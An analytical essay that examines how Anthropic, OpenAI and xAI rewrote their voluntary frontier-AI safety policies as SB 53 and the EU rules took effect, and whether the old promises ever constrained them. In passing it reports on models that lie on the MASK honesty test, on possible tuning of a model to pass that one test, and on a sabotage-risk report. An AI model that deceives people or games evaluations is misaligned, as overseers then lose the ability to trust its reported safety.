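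For Astra, the model report to the AI Office should be more informative. In its legal document, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement. It also promises to update the report if a serious incident undermines that judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when the July incident happened. If OpenAI updated its report on that model in late July, it was following a legal procedure during the first training pause. Outsiders would have to ask for the dates, which the AI Office could check.

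The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. An employee who saw the group overruled for commercial reasons would therefore have a written record to point to, and SB 53 would give her some protection if she reported a breach.

The Illinois audits will be less help with decisions like these, because OpenAI's legal document omits both the promise to halt development and the safeguards at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Investigations and lawsuits could reveal more, because attorneys general can demand internal documents and a trial makes some of them public. Even then, the lawyers' advice would probably stay confidential.

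## What the rewriting of voluntary policies shows about their earlier force

In August 2026, six months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. The company evidently didn't need the promise to make a short pause in 2026, but it may have needed one in earlier years. The withdrawal is better evidence about those years than the pause is. Several companies changed their promises as the laws arrived. When they made the changes, which promises they changed and what reasons they gave are all evidence about how much the old versions had constrained them.

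### What Anthropic had promised

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security was meant to stop most criminals and terrorist groups from stealing a model, and ASL-4 was meant to stop states.

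If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could first use quicker substitutes that gave the same protection. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger measures rarely.

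By 2026, Anthropic's promise to pause until it met its own safeguard standards had two weaknesses. The company had put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, so a pause could matter only at the next thresholds, such as a model that greatly speeds up AI research. Those thresholds called for ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic hadn't yet defined.

The other weakness was a footnote saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this exception in October 2024.

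### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better |
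| A model could help experts make a far worse weapon | ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined | ASL-3 safeguards over more uses, with stronger security only a recommendation to the industry |
| A model could replace a junior researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks of misaligned goals are acceptable | No threshold |
| A model could double the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, internal logging and externally reviewed risk reports |
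| The safeguards aren't ready | Pause training, unless Anthropic uses the exception for rivals | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every close rival has shown that its risks are contained |

Anthropic added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and public risk reports, due every three to six months, that explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report's argument for going ahead rests largely on what rivals are doing anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must approve the report.

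Williams and Freund point out that the update lowered none of the safeguards already in place, but it changed the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### The reasons Anthropic and its staff gave

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but that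 this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. According to Futurism, he told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

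Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite, gives the most detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the expected security standard by then without a pause, potentially of years, or something just as slow, and he thought such a pause would be a mistake for one company acting alone.

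This affected how Anthropic assessed its models. If it declared that a model had crossed the line, its own policy would force it to slow down, at great cost and with little visible public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

The admission of pressure is fairly credible, because it embarrasses his employer. His assurance that the pressure changed nothing is harder to accept, since he has an interest in saying so and outsiders can't check it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Pressure is most likely to matter in a close call like this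 one. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's sabotage risks that day, which covered some of the same ground as the written case that crossing the threshold would have required.

Anthropic lists the political climate among the reasons for the change, but Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the main purpose was to fix design flaws. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. That date is more useful than either list of reasons because it places the start of the effort seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

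### Why SB 53 didn't protect the promise

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it warned that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. In December, it wrote that the law ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than ten weeks later, while the law was in force, Anthropic gave up its best-known commitment, partly because of competition.

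The December statement covers only "achievable transparency practices", such as publishing a framework and a report on each new model, which do not include a promise to stop training. Anthropic had also put its legal promises in a separate compliance framework, so California could not penalize it for changing the voluntary policy.

SB 53 would probably have allowed the change even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the binding document. The Act requires only a published justification, and Anthropic published a long explanation with the new text on the day it took effect. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before any model triggered it, so there was no breach to penalize. Under the Act, a company can therefore abandon a promise as long as it does so publicly.

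The Act may have given Anthropic a reason to withdraw the promise, because it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would make a significant unilateral pause because of such a policy, and a lawyer might worry about advertising a promise that the policy's designer didn't expect the company to keep. No public evidence shows that this affected the decision, and because the effort predates the Act, it could at most have affected the timing.

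### OpenAI's exception and xAI's limit

OpenAI made a similar change when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new text includes an exception for when rivals make risky releases, with tighter conditions than those in Anthropic's footnote. OpenAI must still protect its models better than the rival does and, like Anthropic, must publicly admit what it is doing.

Before any law required a framework, both companies had written themselves an exception in case rivals acted recklessly. A company that saw its safeguards as just for show would have little use for an exception, so OpenAI probably expected that some of its safeguards might become burdensome. But a careful lawyer might add such an exception to any promise as a precaution.

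When critics challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI disputed the meaning of its own wording instead of relying on the exception. Using the exception would have required OpenAI to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards, so reading the wording narrowly was easier. The need for a public admission may therefore have kept the exception from making the rule meaningless, but it did not stop OpenAI from interpreting the rule loosely.

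xAI's limit on dishonesty, which barred models that lied more than half the time on the MASK test, was more precise. xAI still released a coding model well over the limit a week later, arguing that the limit didn't cover coding models. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do.

xAI must have known the coding model's score, or been able to find it out, when it wrote the limit. It either wrote a rule that it already knew its next model would break, or hadn't considered which models the rule covered. Neither suggests that the rule influenced that release.

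Gallagher also reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The promise may have led xAI to train the model to lie less so that it could be released. But xAI could also have tuned the model to this one test, or the score could be a coincidence. If xAI published scores from successive versions during training, outsiders could see whether the company kept working until the score fell below 50 percent and then stopped.

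### Four explanations and what each predicts

Some people infer from these changes that the old promises never constrained anyone much. Others infer that the promises did constrain companies, which dropped them because keeping them had become burdensome. A third view, which is compatible with either of the first two, is that competition and improving models drove the changes and the new laws had little to do with them. A fourth possibility is that the laws drove the changes.

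| Explanation | When changes should come | Which promises should go | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promises never constrained much | At any time, with little effort | Any, since none costs anything | Anthropic's rewrite took a year and kept the safeguards already in use |
| Keeping them had become expensive | Shortly before a promise takes effect | The costliest, while cheap ones stay | Anthropic dropped the pause and the state-proof security standard |
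| Competition and better models drove the change | As models near thresholds, whatever the legal calendar | Those that cost ground to rivals | The push began before SB 53 was law, and Kaplan cited competitors |
| The laws drove the change | Near legal deadlines | Those a prosecutor could enforce | The pause wasn't enforceable, but the separate legal documents are thinner |

### Whether the old promises constrained anyone

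Some evidence supports the first explanation. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, whatever its policy said. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies.

For safeguards short of a pause, the evidence points the other way. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests are the best example. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made them so hard to bypass without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritised the classifiers behind the filters largely because the policy required robustness, and the published goal made it easier to get help from busy teams. Those teams had to build the filters into Anthropic's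 products, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide who should be exempt and get partner companies to comply.

Anthropic also accepted these burdens without proof that the safeguards were necessary. It switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that followed only its own estimate of the danger might well have waited. Other developers adopted similar filters, so Anthropic might eventually have built its own without the policy, but probably later and less thoroughly.

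Karnofsky spent a year on the rewrite and found it laborious, even though he was an influential insider who wanted the change. That is hard to explain if the policy had no force.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from routine security improvements. If he is right, the policy improved the measures it named and perhaps weakened others. It may also have made staff less candid, because it rewarded them for finding that a model was safe. The assumption that a policy never makes conduct worse is therefore reasonable for the filters but doubtful for the honesty of risk assessments.

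### What the withdrawal says about cost

A company can keep a promise, break it in public, or withdraw it before it takes effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the promise would mean a long pause costing $10 billion, breaking it would cost $2 billion in lost trust, and withdrawing it early would cost $0.5 billion. The company would withdraw it early, and would do the same if breaking it cost $20 billion. If breaking it cost only $0.1 billion, the company would leave the promise in place and break it when it took effect.

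A withdrawal therefore suggests that breaking the promise would have hurt the company. It doesn't show that the company would ever have paused, because a company gains by withdrawing early whether its promise was weak or strong. Promises that are easy to keep should survive, and Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it said it had put in place at reasonable cost.

Anthropic's earlier revisions follow the same pattern.

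| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The interval between full rounds of testing, from three months to six | Its latest round had finished three days late |
| March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one | It switched on ASL-3 two months later |
| May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | It switched on ASL-3 that month |
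| February 2026 | The pause and the junior-researcher threshold | It had just found that threshold hard to rule out |

Most of these changes came as a promise was about to become demanding, or just after Anthropic had missed it. This supports the view that the promises were burdensome. A more charitable reading is that a company may discover a rule is badly designed only when it tries to follow it. Anthropic said the three-month interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The revisions also added requirements, such as the new internal reports and the threshold for AI research in the October 2024 version.

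The best evidence of whether a promise was burdensome or badly designed is what replaced it. If Anthropic were fixing a flawed test, one would expect it to substitute a better test. It replaced the pause commitment with reports and goals that don't require it to stop. These may be more useful in practice, as Karnofsky argues, but they can't do what the pause was meant to do. It therefore seems more likely that Anthropic dropped the pause because it was burdensome than because it was badly designed.

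### Competition, better models and the law

Competition led Anthropic to withdraw the promise, but it doesn't explain the timing. The company already had rivals in 2023, and METR's introduction to such policies from that year, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested an exception for developers whose competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic acted when it did because its models had improved and, by 2026, were approaching thresholds that had once been distant.

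The law explains less of the rewriting, since Karnofsky's effort and OpenAI's exception both predate the EU duties and SB 53. Companies expected some regulation throughout this period, so they may have been acting in anticipation of it. But a company preparing for SB 53 would have had more reason to soften the promises it could be penalized for breaking, and Anthropic had already kept the pause out of its legal document. The law's influence is easier to see in Anthropic's decision to write that document separately.

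What the laws left out may have mattered more than what they required. Kaplan's argument depends on rivals being free to continue while Anthropic stops. If SB 53 had required every large developer to stop at the same threshold, Anthropic could have kept its promise without losing ground to the companies the law covered, and withdrawing it would have been harder to justify. Anthropic's list of reasons, which includes the political shift against regulation, supports this. On this reading, voluntary promises of this kind can last only while keeping them requires little sacrifice or while rivals face the same demand.

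### Developers that published near a legal deadline

Anthropic published its policy almost two years before any law required one, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. An imminent legal deadline can't explain those dates, although the companies may have hoped to influence future rules.

xAI was much later. It promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework, and its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The more complete version came in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted and shortly after the EU duties began. By then xAI had signed the EU Code's safety chapter, which requires a framework. The voluntary deadline produced an outline, and a usable text appeared only around the legal one.

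xAI's case alone is weak evidence that the law was the cause. The company might have been slow, or might have responded to criticism of Grok 4, which it had released in July without the usual safety documentation. Mistral signed both the Seoul pledge and the EU Code, but reviewers still couldn't find a public framework from it, so a legal deadline doesn't necessarily produce one.

Comparing late publishers with early ones also doesn't show that the early ones behaved well because of their documents. Early publication is mainly a sign that a company already cared about safety, much as German firms that adopted the accounting standards early already had reasons to inform investors. Karnofsky's account of the filters is stronger evidence that the documents had an effect of their own, because it describes a company that already cared and still needed a written goal to get its teams to cooperate.

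Karnofsky expects less from such commitments at a company with little interest of its own in reducing risk. If the company made them only to look good, he writes, they probably have little or no effect, and it will abandon them once they clearly matter. He still hopes that other companies will publish risk reports and roadmaps, because outsiders could compare them and press for better ones. If he is right about the old commitments, they had a considerable effect on a few safeguards at Anthropic and almost none at any company that made them only for show, so an average across companies would describe neither.

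His view also implies that the law can add more at companies with little interest of their own in safety, and xAI's handling of its dishonesty limit suggests that it may be one of them. If xAI still relies on the August 2025 text as its framework under SB 53, it could now be penalized for releasing another model that lies more than half the time. If it raises the limit or drops the test before such a release, it will have done what Anthropic did and changed a commitment before having to meet it.
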